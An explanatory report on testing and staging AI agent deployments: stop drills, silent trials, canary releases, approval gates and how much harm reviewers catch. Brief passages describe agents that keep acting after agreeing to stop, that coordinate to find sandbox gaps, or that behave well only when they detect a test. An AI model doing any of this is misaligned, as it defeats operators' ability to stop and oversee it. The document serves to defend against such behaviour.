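| Logs out of reach | Tries to change and delete log entries using the agent's account, then deletes the workspace | The complete log survives and includes the attempts |
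| Stop order | Stops a team of agents in the middle of a task | After the time limit, nothing acts, connects or restarts |

The tester should run the first three checks with an ordinary script under the agent's account. Asking the agent to break out is a weaker test, because if it declines, the tester doesn't learn whether the network would have blocked the attempt.

A failed connection to a forbidden address doesn't prove that the boundary works, because the workspace may have lost its network link altogether. The tester also needs to check that the workspace can reach an address on the permitted list. The organisation should own the test addresses so that, if the boundary fails, test traffic doesn't reach a stranger.

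Revocation can fail because some services check a key only when a session opens, so the session continues after the key is revoked. Others accept a signed pass until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. An organisation that wants access to these services to end within five minutes therefore needs passes that last no longer than that. The time limit should depend on how much the agent could do before the pass expires. For example, an agent that sends ten emails a second can send 3,000 in five minutes.

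The NCSC advises keeping the agent's transcripts together with records from the surrounding sandbox, such as network traffic and proxy activity, and making the logs tamper-proof where possible. A transcript shows the agent's tool calls, but a script the agent launched may make connections that appear only in the network log. A connection with no matching tool call is worth investigating.

### The stand-down drill

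The fourth check needs the most preparation. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire published a proposal for a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. Under the proposal, agents should get no access to an organisation's systems until the organisation is sure they will stop, and the drill must include agents working as a team.

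The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. An agent that has agreed to stop can carry on working if the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, still accepts its requests, so the agent's reply to a stop order is weak evidence that it has stopped. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means an agent that obeys during a drill may not obey in deployment.

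Stopping one process may not be enough either. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. According to Turner, the NCSC wants operators to be able to cut network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agents and the model. A drill could run as follows:

1. Operators start the whole team on a long task in a closed copy of the real environment, including any scheduled jobs and helper programs.
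2. They give the stop order at a moment the agents cannot predict, and withhold it from one agent to see whether that agent continues or restarts the others.
3. From outside the workspace, they block tool requests, cut the network and the link to the model, and revoke all credentials.
4. They watch the independent logs for new connections, file changes, running programs and requests to the model.

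Monitoring during the drill should last longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs. If the agents can set up a nightly job, an hour without activity doesn't show that everything has stopped. The drill should also test whether agents that are meant to work separately can exchange messages, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Having more agents makes it more likely that at least one will find a gap in the boundary. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70%, and that agent could tell the others if they shared a message board.

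A single successful drill is weak evidence. As a rule of thumb, if a test never fails in a number of independent trials, the failure rate is below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Thirty clean drills therefore rule out a failure rate above about 10%, and 300 rule out one above about 1%. Drills that vary the task and the moment of the stop reveal more than repeats of the same drill. Any change of model, tools or permissions calls for new drills, because the old results came from a different system.

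The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run agents during office hours at first and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works at those hours and never asks permission. He says someone has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting". At least one drill should therefore take place at night, with only the staff who would normally be on duty.

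## Silent trials, small releases and the conditions for widening use

A successful night-time drill shows that staff can stop an agent, but not that the agent is good enough at its job to work on real patients or servers. Operators usually assess its performance in stages, and each stage exposes more people to its mistakes.

| Stage | What the system does | What operators can learn |
|---|---|---|
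| Offline test | Works on stored cases with known answers | Whether it can do the task at all |
| Silent trial | Works on live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Whether it copes with current data, and whether the data arrive in time |
| Small release | Acts on a few cases | How people respond, and what its actions change |
| Wider release | Acts on more cases, at more sites or with more powers | How often rare errors happen, and how sites differ |
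| Full use | Acts on every case within its remit | Whether its performance lasts |

Each stage of testing catches different faults. According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a test on another hospital's stored records shows whether a model still works with different patients and machines. A silent trial also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the system raises more alerts than staff could handle. Only a study in which staff see the output can show whether it changes their decisions or their patients' health.

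Offline tests come first because they are cheap and harm nobody, but their results are harder to interpret when the system is an agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with no change to the system. An agent that fails a task one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test but only about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, so testers should repeat each test. They should also examine the *trajectory*, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, because Huo and colleagues note that many failures are visible only there. For example, an agent might produce a correct report after opening files it should not have read.

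Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A silent trial also makes this harder because the cases are real, but an agent that checks whether its actions took effect could still notice that they didn't.

### A silent trial of chest X-ray software

Hospitals in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to decide how an AI system should sort chest X-rays. The system, made by Annalise.ai, looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, none of which is simply "cancer". Each hospital has to choose in advance which abnormalities move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians from seven NHS trusts made that choice.

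The researchers used two groups of X-rays. The first came from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality. The second consisted of 13,802 consecutive X-rays that GPs requested in June and July 2024, while the system ran in shadow mode. The first group showed how many cancers a given list of abnormalities would catch, and the second showed how many ordinary patients it would send to the front of the queue. The silent trial could not have measured both, because only about 138 of the GPs' patients would have had a detectable lung cancer, and the researchers would have had to follow up everyone to identify them.

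| List of abnormalities | Number on the list | Known cancers flagged | GP X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority findings with the strongest statistical link to cancer | 18 | 1,164 (90.8%) | 10.8% |
| Selected after review by clinicians | 32 | 1,229 (95.9%) | 21.6% |
| All high-priority findings | 41 | 1,247 (97.3%) | 37.9% |

The clinicians settled on the list of 32. It flags 65 more of the known cancers than the shortest list but makes twice as many X-rays urgent. The longest list would have caught another 18 cancers but made more than a third of all X-rays urgent, which defeats much of the purpose of a queue. Statistics alone would have been a poor guide, because arthritis of the spine was also more common in the cancer group, whose patients were 12 years older on average.

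The results informed the settings for live use and the *safety case*, the document in which an NHS organisation explains why a system is safe enough to deploy. Without these results, a hospital would have based both on the supplier's figures and its own intuition.

Some of the numbers are weaker than they look. Bramley and colleagues estimate that 99.95% of patients whose X-rays the system doesn't flag have no detectable lung cancer. But they assumed that only 1% of the GPs' patients had such a cancer, so a system that never flagged anybody would score 99%. The 95.9% figure covers only cancers that appeared in the original report, so it leaves out those that radiologists missed. The clinicians also chose the list using the same data that produced its score, and Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for other patients. The authors' affiliations include Annalise.ai and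 Sectra, which supplied the software platform.

### How much silent trials vary

A model built to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction shows why silent trials are useful. On stored cases it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that if it compared an infant who had an obstruction with one who didn't, it would rank them correctly 90% of the time. In the silent trial, where no infant's treatment depended on its predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. *The silent trial* (2022) reports that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial cases.

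A fall of that size is unusual, but smaller ones are common. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that good results on stored data frequently did not persist in later evaluations. There were exceptions, including a model that maintained its performance as the clinical context changed. The same pattern appears with agents. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. In a three-month silent trial in 2025, it processed 884 notes and did worse than it had on older ones. Its severity grades matched the human reviewers' in 62% of notes.

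"Silent trial" can mean different things. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, defines one strictly as a test in which a frozen model runs on live data where staff will eventually use it and clinicians can't see its predictions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) uses "silent deployment" for a study in which five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore read the chatbot's answers after deciding what to do. This order protects the current patient, but a nurse who has read the answer may treat the next patient differently.

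Trials also differ in size and length. The Manchester trial covered 13,802 X-rays in two months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run with 1,052 admissions at GOSH, a children's hospital. The right size depends on how rare the errors are, so neither trial is obviously too small.

A review by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) confirms that this variety is widespread. According to El Arab and colleagues, the review found large differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance for silent trials of AI in healthcare. Adelaide University, which was behind the review, adds in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that measures of success also vary hugely. A hospital told that a product "passed its silent trial" should therefore ask whether the model changed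 during the trial, who saw the output, how the researchers established the right answers, and which patients they left out.

### What a silent trial cannot show

Clinicians don't see a system's output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show how well they would use it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment also can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a language model improved doctors' average performance at reading brain scans but also led them to change some decisions wrongly. In the Manchester trial, moving about 3,000 of the 13,802 X-rays to the front of the queue would have made other patients wait longer, but Bramley and colleagues couldn't measure how the delay would affect them.

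Silent trials are even less informative when the system is an agent. The X-ray software gives one set of answers per image, so running it silently loses little. An agent that repairs servers might restart one, read the new logs and use them to choose its next step. In a silent trial the server never restarts, so there are no new logs. Operators can compare the agent's first proposal with what an engineer did, but testing later steps requires a simulated server, which may behave differently from the real one.

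Once a system goes live, its actions change the data that operators use to judge it. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a nurse gives treatment, and the patient recovers. The record now shows a warning with no deterioration after it, which looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite work showing that such feedback loops can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that retraining it in response can do harm. Operators who only compare accuracy before and after launch could therefore send a useful system back to an earlier stage. Comparing the health of similar patients treated with and without the system is slower but avoids this mistake.

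### Canary releases and the trouble with agents

A canary release compares two versions on live work, so the operator should choose at random which work goes to the new one. Assigning by user rather than by request is best, since a customer who alternates between versions may get contradictory answers.

*Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, adapts canary releases for agents. A new version must pass tests of its behaviour, including how often it completes tasks, invents facts or picks the wrong tool, and then a security scan. The operator then sends it a share of the traffic, and an alarm automatically restores the previous version if quality falls below a set level. AWS says this can cut the time it takes to respond to a fault from hours to minutes.

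The method works best when failures are easy to count, which they often aren't with agents. A web server reports an error when it can't load a page, but an agent that emails the wrong customer just reports that it sent the email. A person or an independent program therefore has to judge a sample of the results and compare failure rates, rather than look for identical output, because an agent can give several acceptable answers to the same request.

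Harm may also appear late. Huo and colleagues explain that an error in an agent's first step can go unnoticed until the end of the task, and coding tasks often take more than 40 steps. Outside the software, the delay can be much longer. An accounting agent could put payments in the wrong category without anyone noticing until the end of the quarter, and a one-hour canary would miss the error. Teams can partly address this by measuring something that happens sooner and tends to accompany the harm, as *AI as an intervention* recommends for silent trials. The accounting team could check each day whether a random sample of payments is in the right category.

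Since a rollback can't unsend an email or move a payment to the right category, operators should record which version took each action so they can find every affected case. They should also start each new version on actions that are easy to reverse, such as those in Waghmare and Sufi's class R1, and add the others only once it has a track record.

A new agent can distort the comparison with the old version by changing data they share. If it corrupts some addresses in a shared customer database, the old version will also start sending letters to the wrong places. Both failure rates rise, the gap between them stays small, and the canary release appears safe. Operators can prevent this by giving the two versions separate customers or records, or detect it by comparing both with last month's failure rate.

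AWS advises teams to trigger a rollback on purpose before they need one, because an untested procedure may not work. Rolling back an agent means restoring its earlier prompt, settings and tools as well as its code. If the earlier version used a model hosted by another company, and that company has since retired it, the team may be unable to restore that version.

### How many cases a stage needs

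The rule used earlier for stand-down drills also gives the size of a stage. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One serious error raises the figure to about 4.7/n.

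| Cases | 95% upper bound after no serious errors | After one serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.016% |

A system that has made no errors in a trial may still have an error rate too high for wide use. A clinic that has seen 250 correct prescription renewals in a row can't rule out an error rate just under 1.2%. If it then lets the system handle 2,000 renewals a day, it could have up to 24 serious errors a day. Expanding to 100 renewals a day first would limit that to about one, and the extra cases would soon give the clinic a better estimate of the error rate.

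The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, then 500 apparently clean cases give a bound of 0.75% instead of 0.6%. Similar cases also provide less evidence. Five hundred renewals of the same blood-pressure drug provide almost no evidence about asthma inhalers. And if only 20 of 500 patients have kidney disease, the bound for that group is about 14%. A stage should therefore include enough of the patients or servers that a mistake would harm most.

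A canary requires a different calculation because the operator expects some failures and wants to know whether the new version fails more often than the old one. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 1.5%. In 10,000 requests, the operator would expect 100 failures at the old rate, give or take about 10 by chance (the *standard error*). The new version would produce about 150, which is 5 standard errors above 100, so the difference is almost certainly real.

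With 1,000 requests, the operator would expect 10 failures, give or take about 3. The new version produces about 15, which is only 1.6 standard errors higher. A healthy version would do as badly or worse about one time in twelve. An operator who reversed every release with this result would therefore often be reacting to noise, but ignoring it here would let a 50% increase in failures through.

Both calculations treat the old version's 1% as known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a control group of another 10,000 requests, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors instead of 5, which is still fairly clear.

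Large web services receive 10,000 requests in minutes, but many agents never will. If an agent handles 400 tasks a day and 5% of them go to the new version, that version would need 500 days to reach 10,000. Giving it a larger share would speed this up but expose more people to it. The operator can also run both versions on the same saved cases, so that differences between cases don't affect the comparison, or count smaller mistakes that happen more often, such as drafts that a reviewer had to correct. Sometimes a canary can't detect the fault in question, so a person should keep checking each action.

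### Writing a gate

A gate needs a measure, a threshold, a minimum time, a person who decides, and a rule for moving backwards. Here is how a clinic might write one for a hypothetical renewal system that is about to move from a doctor checking every renewal to a doctor checking a sample:

| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Renewals that could have seriously harmed the patient, as judged by a doctor who didn't approve them |
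| Threshold | None in 1,500 consecutive renewals, which gives an upper bound of 0.2% |
| Minimum time | Eight weeks, even if the 1,500 renewals take only two |
| Who decides | The medical director, who doesn't run the project and hasn't promised anyone a launch date |
| What sends it back | After the move, one serious error brings back full checking, and a second suspends the system |

The minimum time allows for side effects that take weeks to develop and for changes that may not occur in the first two weeks, such as a holiday with fewer staff.

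An article on the legal site Mondaq about contracts for AI pilots says the parties should agree on who evaluates the system, what they compare it with, and how they treat excluded or failed transactions. Otherwise a supplier can lower the reported error rate by leaving out every case the agent didn't finish. The parties should also distinguish problems that call for a repair and a new test from those that pause or end the pilot. The article suggests that measuring how many errors human reviewers catch may matter as much as measuring how many the agent makes. It also says that a successful pilot shouldn't automatically lead to deployment.

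AWS suggests starting with thresholds close to the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. Thresholds that are too loose let bad versions pass, and ones that are too tight block useful improvements. Starting from current performance is reasonable for task completion but not for serious harm, because the current level of harm may already be unacceptable. For serious harm, the organisation should start with the harm it can tolerate and work back to an error rate.

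A strict threshold will also delay some good systems. One with a true error rate of one in 2,000, four times better than the clinic's bound, would still make a serious error somewhere in 1,500 renewals about half the time. The clinic may then be tempted to make a small fix and restart the count, but a system whose true error rate is still 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The clinic should therefore decide in advance what happens after a failure. It could, for instance, allow one serious error if it extends the count to about 2,400 renewals, which gives roughly the same bound.

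A team that watches too many measures will get frequent false alarms. If it watches 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off about 64% of the time. After enough false alarms, people stop taking alarms seriously. It is better to name two or three measures that can stop a release and use the rest for diagnosis.

### Starting again after a change

Like a stand-down drill, a stage provides evidence only about the version tested. If a clinic checks 250 renewals from one version and 250 from the next and finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 1.2% for each version. The clinic can't pool all 500 cases to claim a bound of 0.6% for the current version, because the change may have introduced a fault that the earlier cases couldn't reveal.

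Even a new prompt counts as a change, because adding "be concise" to an agent's instructions might make it leave out a warning about drug interactions. A new data source can have just as large an effect. El Arab and colleagues cite a monitoring study that linked unstable results partly to changes in how the hospital routed images to the software.

Some changes don't need to go back to the first offline test. Correcting a spelling mistake in a greeting might need only the automatic tests and a short canary release, while a new model should repeat the silent trial. The organisation should define which changes count as small or large before anyone proposes one, and treat unclear ones as large. If it saves the cases from last month's silent trial, a new version can work through them overnight. Google, for example, evaluates its repair agents nightly.

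A system can also change without any action by the organisation using it, because a supplier updates a hosted model without telling its customers or because the system retrains itself on new data. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, advise against unsupervised retraining in healthcare because it can change a system's behaviour without anyone having checked the result. Customers can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before replacing it. The Mondaq article also recommends a contract that stops the supplier from expanding an agent's access or autonomy without written approval.

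Restarting the stages makes patients and customers wait longer for any improvement. If a supplier replaces its model every two months and a full set of stages takes three months, an organization that installs every update will never finish. It can skip some updates, as long as it still installs urgent security fixes.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 the risk of letting one kind of change bypass the stages. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software gradually, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out frequent small files specifying new attacks to look for, and these went to every customer at once.

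On 19 July one of those files crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those kept crashing as they started up, so technicians had to delete the file from them by hand.

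CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a file that used 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. As a result, the software tried to read memory that it shouldn't have. Earlier files of the same kind had worked because they hadn't used the twenty-first piece in a way that exposed the fault. A separate fault in the program that checked files before release let this one through.

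The crashes were immediate and obvious, so a canary release to 1% of the computers, followed by a wait of a few minutes, would have limited the damage to roughly 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, starting with a canary. It also added checks to the software and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. The old practice was understandable, since a file describing a new attack is most useful on the day the attack appears.

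An AI agent's prompt is the equivalent of those small files. Because a prompt is only text, a team may release new code in careful stages and still edit the prompt for all users in a single afternoon. To avoid this, AWS's guidance recommends putting prompts and settings through the same tests and staged release as the code.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

AI developers also release models in stages, though not always to measure errors. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

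OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what they could do with it. Its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities went first to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it would monitor the model's performance in this group and widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". A head start also lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gives the same reason for starting with businesses.

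The group is less useful for estimating misuse. People whose job is to protect power grids are unlikely to attack one, so a trial among them that finds no misuse is weak evidence of what will happen when the capabilities reach a wider public. "The right calibration" is also a judgement with no numerical threshold. OpenAI may have stricter criteria internally, but outsiders can't tell from that phrase whether the model has met them.

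The general version spread much faster. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and promised wider access "over the coming days". 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans got Astra a day later, and people on the $20 Plus plan a few hours after that. A day is long enough to find crashes, overloaded servers and some obvious misuse, but for harm that takes weeks to appear, OpenAI had to rely on its earlier tests, its safeguards and its monitoring after release.

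The limits on Plus subscribers don't look much like containment either. Notebookcheck reports that these subscribers could use Astra in Codex, which writes software, and in Work, an agent for longer jobs, but not in ordinary chat. A rollout meant to begin with the least risky use would more naturally have started with chat.

A company that adopts Astra still has to run its own staged deployment, because OpenAI's tests don't cover that company's records, staff or permissions. OpenAI lets administrators restrict the model to approved websites and applications, manage uploads and downloads, and require approval before consequential actions. Administrators can relax these limits later, but OpenAI leaves it to each customer to decide what evidence would justify doing so.

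## Placing points where a person can intervene before harm

Hospitals make a similar decision about every trainee doctor. At first the trainee examines the patient and proposes a treatment, and a senior doctor must approve it before anyone acts. Later the trainee handles some tasks alone but still needs a senior doctor's approval for others.

### How trainee doctors earn independence

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into *entrustable professional activities*, tasks that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. The purpose, as ten Cate explains in *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (2013), is to help teachers decide how much supervision a trainee needs. His scale has five levels, shown here with a rough equivalent for AI agents:

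| Level | What the trainee does | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes only | Silent trial |
| 2 | Acts under direct supervision | A person approves each action beforehand |
| 3 | Acts alone, with a supervisor quickly available | The agent acts, escalates doubtful cases, and a person can step in |
| 4 | Acts unsupervised, with at most a later review | People review a sample of its actions afterwards |
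| 5 | Supervises more junior trainees | The agent approves the actions of other agents |

Levels are set separately for each task, so a trainee may be at level 4 for taking blood and level 2 for inserting a chest drain. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* applies this reasoning to AI used in teaching. For example, a chatbot may be suitable for low-stakes practice in taking a patient's history but unsafe as the only source of feedback on how a student talks to patients.

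The step from level 2 to level 4 is large. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a Taiwanese training scheme for radiation technologists that makes the step more gradual by dividing level 3 into three stages. The supervisor first checks every item, then only the key ones, and finally only those that seem to need checking. An organisation can reduce its checks on an agent in the same way.

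Reviewing others' work (level 5) is the last stage a trainee reaches. It is tempting to start AI at that stage because a second model is the cheapest reviewer available, even though it may miss the same errors as the first.

Researchers who test drugs also write *stopping rules* before they enrol the first patient. A committee independent of the manufacturer looks at the results at agreed times and can end the trial if the drug is hurting people. The rules have to allow for repeated looks, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. A committee that looked five times, and stopped whenever the difference between the drug and control groups had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, would stop about 14% of trials of a drug that does nothing. An operator who checks an agent's error rate every evening also risks false alarms. It makes sense to require stronger evidence at early looks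 before stopping the agent over ordinary measures of quality, but to stop it at once after a single serious injury.

### Bressman's proposal to license clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose a licensing system for generative AI based on the medical model. The US Food and Drug Administration treats clinical software as a medical device. This approach suits a program that does one thing, such as sorting scans, but a generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions.

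According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the proposal would first require a system to pass tests of defined skills, a kind of national examination for AI. The system would then complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and each hospital could set tighter limits. Every year the system would take updated tests and a board would review its clinical results. The board could put the system on probation, require a repair, or revoke the licence.

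Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support the idea, particularly for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision, according to Penn LDI.

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, a Health Affairs Forefront article, Bressman (2026) uses the proposal to criticise the state's trial. He objects to letting companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are good enough, and study performance after deployment. A model that passes an ordinary medical examination doesn't reassure him either, because it can still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. He wants common national standards and wants developers to measure those risks before deployment.

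The residency is probably the most valuable part of the proposal because some faults appear only in live use, as the silent trial of the kidney model showed. The yearly test is weaker because a supplier may replace its model several times between tests.

The proposal would also make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for mistakes in higher-risk functions and under restricted licences, while developers would become liable as autonomy increased. This gives developers a good reason to make autonomous systems safe. It could also give them a reason to keep a doctor's signature on every decision, even if the doctor barely reads the decision before signing.

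### Where a model differs from a trainee

Suppose a doctor makes a particular mistake in one case out of 10,000 and sees 5,000 patients a year. The mistake happens about once every two years. A model with the same flaw that handles 100,000 cases a day makes the mistake ten times a day.

The senior doctors who countersign may still not notice the pattern. If those 100,000 cases come from 1,000 clinics, each clinic sees the mistake about once every 100 days, and its doctor will probably treat it as a one-off. Anyone who could see every clinic's corrections would have ten examples by the end of the first day. Countersigning therefore works much better for AI if clinics send their corrections to one place. Bressman and his co-authors propose a public database of disciplined models, which would help, but a model would enter it only after somebody had recognised the pattern.

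Copies are also easier to correct, because a developer can fix them all at once, while a senior doctor has to correct each trainee separately. But the fixed model is a new version, and people have to check again whether they can trust it, because the fix may have made it worse at other tasks. This is less of a risk with trainees, who don't usually forget how to prescribe when they get better at reading X-rays.

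### When each kind of intervention acts

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval requirements can relax as the agent shows it is reliable. When an agent delegates work to other agents, possibly in another organisation, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

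| Intervention point | When a person can act | Harm for which it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | Harm from waiting, or from what the agent did while preparing its proposal |
| Delay with a right of veto | During a fixed waiting period | Harm that nobody recognises before the period ends |
| Escalation by the system | When the system detects a problem | Harm from errors the system doesn't detect |
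| Review afterwards | Hours or weeks after the action | The first irreversible harm |
| Emergency stop | Once somebody or something raises an alarm | Anything the agent has already finished |

Approval is the strongest of these, but it still carries risks. A patient can run out of insulin while a renewal waits in a doctor's queue. An agent preparing a proposal may also type a patient's name into an outside search engine before anyone sees the proposal.

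A delay with a right of veto takes less work than reviewing every action, because most actions go ahead without anyone having to respond. For example, an agent could notify the owners of accounts that look unused and delete the accounts after 14 days unless somebody objects. The owners know better than any reviewer whether they still need the accounts. But silence counts as consent, and the log won't show whether an owner who didn't reply agreed or was on holiday. A veto is therefore a poor safeguard when an agent could delete the only copy of something.

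If a model escalates only the cases it recognises as difficult, it will miss cases where it is confident but wrong. Fixed triggers are more dependable than the model's estimate of its uncertainty. For example, ordinary code can escalate every prescription renewal for a patient over 80 or every payment to a new account.

A later review can protect future patients from receiving the wrong drug, though it comes too late for the first patient who does. Some harms, such as a side effect that develops over a month, are visible only at that point.

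An emergency stop is useful when harm accumulates, as when an agent is sending thousands of wrong letters, but not when a single action does all the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, particularly when their actions are consequential and irreversible. Some cloud operators let software reduce an agent's authority automatically.

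Waghmare and Sufi's classes of reversibility are a reasonable guide to choosing between these points. Later review is often enough for an action that the organisation can undo by restoring a backup (R1). A veto suits many actions that the organisation can put right at a known cost (R2), and anything harder to undo needs approval. An organisation can combine the points, and a prescribing system should probably have all five.

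The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls keeping a human in the loop "often impractical", because of automation bias and because some systems make decisions too quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Most organisations will therefore check only some actions, and they need to know how much protection that gives them.

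### How much harm a reviewer stops

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Software ranks the actions by risk, and people check the riskiest 100 before they take effect. Those 100 contain 8 of the harmful actions, and the reviewers catch 70% of them:

**harmful actions stopped = harmful actions × share that reaches a reviewer × share the reviewer catches**

Suppose an AI attempts 10 harmful actions a day, and a reviewer checks 80% of them and catches 70% of those. The reviewer then stops 10 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 5.6 a day on average. The other 4.4 go through, 2 because nobody checked them and 2.4 because the reviewer missed them. Including checks of harmless actions, the reviewer makes 100 checks a day, which take 5 hours at 3 minutes each.

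| What changes | Hours of checking | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| People check a random 100 | 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| The riskiest 100 contain all 10 | 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Reviewers catch 35% | 5 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| People check 200, which contain 9 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| The same 200, but tired reviewers catch 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
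| People check all 1,000 | 50 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| The agent takes 2,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the 100 checked contain 10 | 5 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

Sorting matters most at first, because without it five hours of work stop less than one harmful action a day. Once the sorting is good, improving the catch rate can help more, since a perfect catch rate would stop another 2.4 harmful actions a day, compared with another 1.4 for perfect sorting.

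Extra checking achieves the least. The first 100 checks stop one harmful action for every 54 minutes of work. The remaining 900 actions include only 2 harmful ones, so checking them stops one for every 32 hours. Extra checking can also do harm if it tires the reviewers, as in the row where they check twice as many actions but stop fewer harmful ones. A sudden surge of cases creates the same risk.

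The organisation also has to check whether its sorting works. If reviewers never look at the other 900 actions, they can't know whether those contain 2 harmful ones or 20. Checking a random 50 of the 900 each day would take two and a half hours. If the 900 contain 2 harmful actions and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they check, they would find one about every 13 days. More frequent finds would suggest that the ranking is worse than the organisation thought.

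The example counts all harmful actions equally. In practice, software should rank actions by likely damage as well as by the chance of an error, since one wrong dose of a blood thinner can do more harm than fifty wrong appointment times.

### Whether clinicians catch AI errors

The 70% in the example is an assumption. Controlled studies of clinicians give figures well above and below it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

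The most relevant cases for oversight are the 48 in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The sources may not have caused all of that difference, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Still, a citation beside a proposed action shouldn't reassure a reviewer much.

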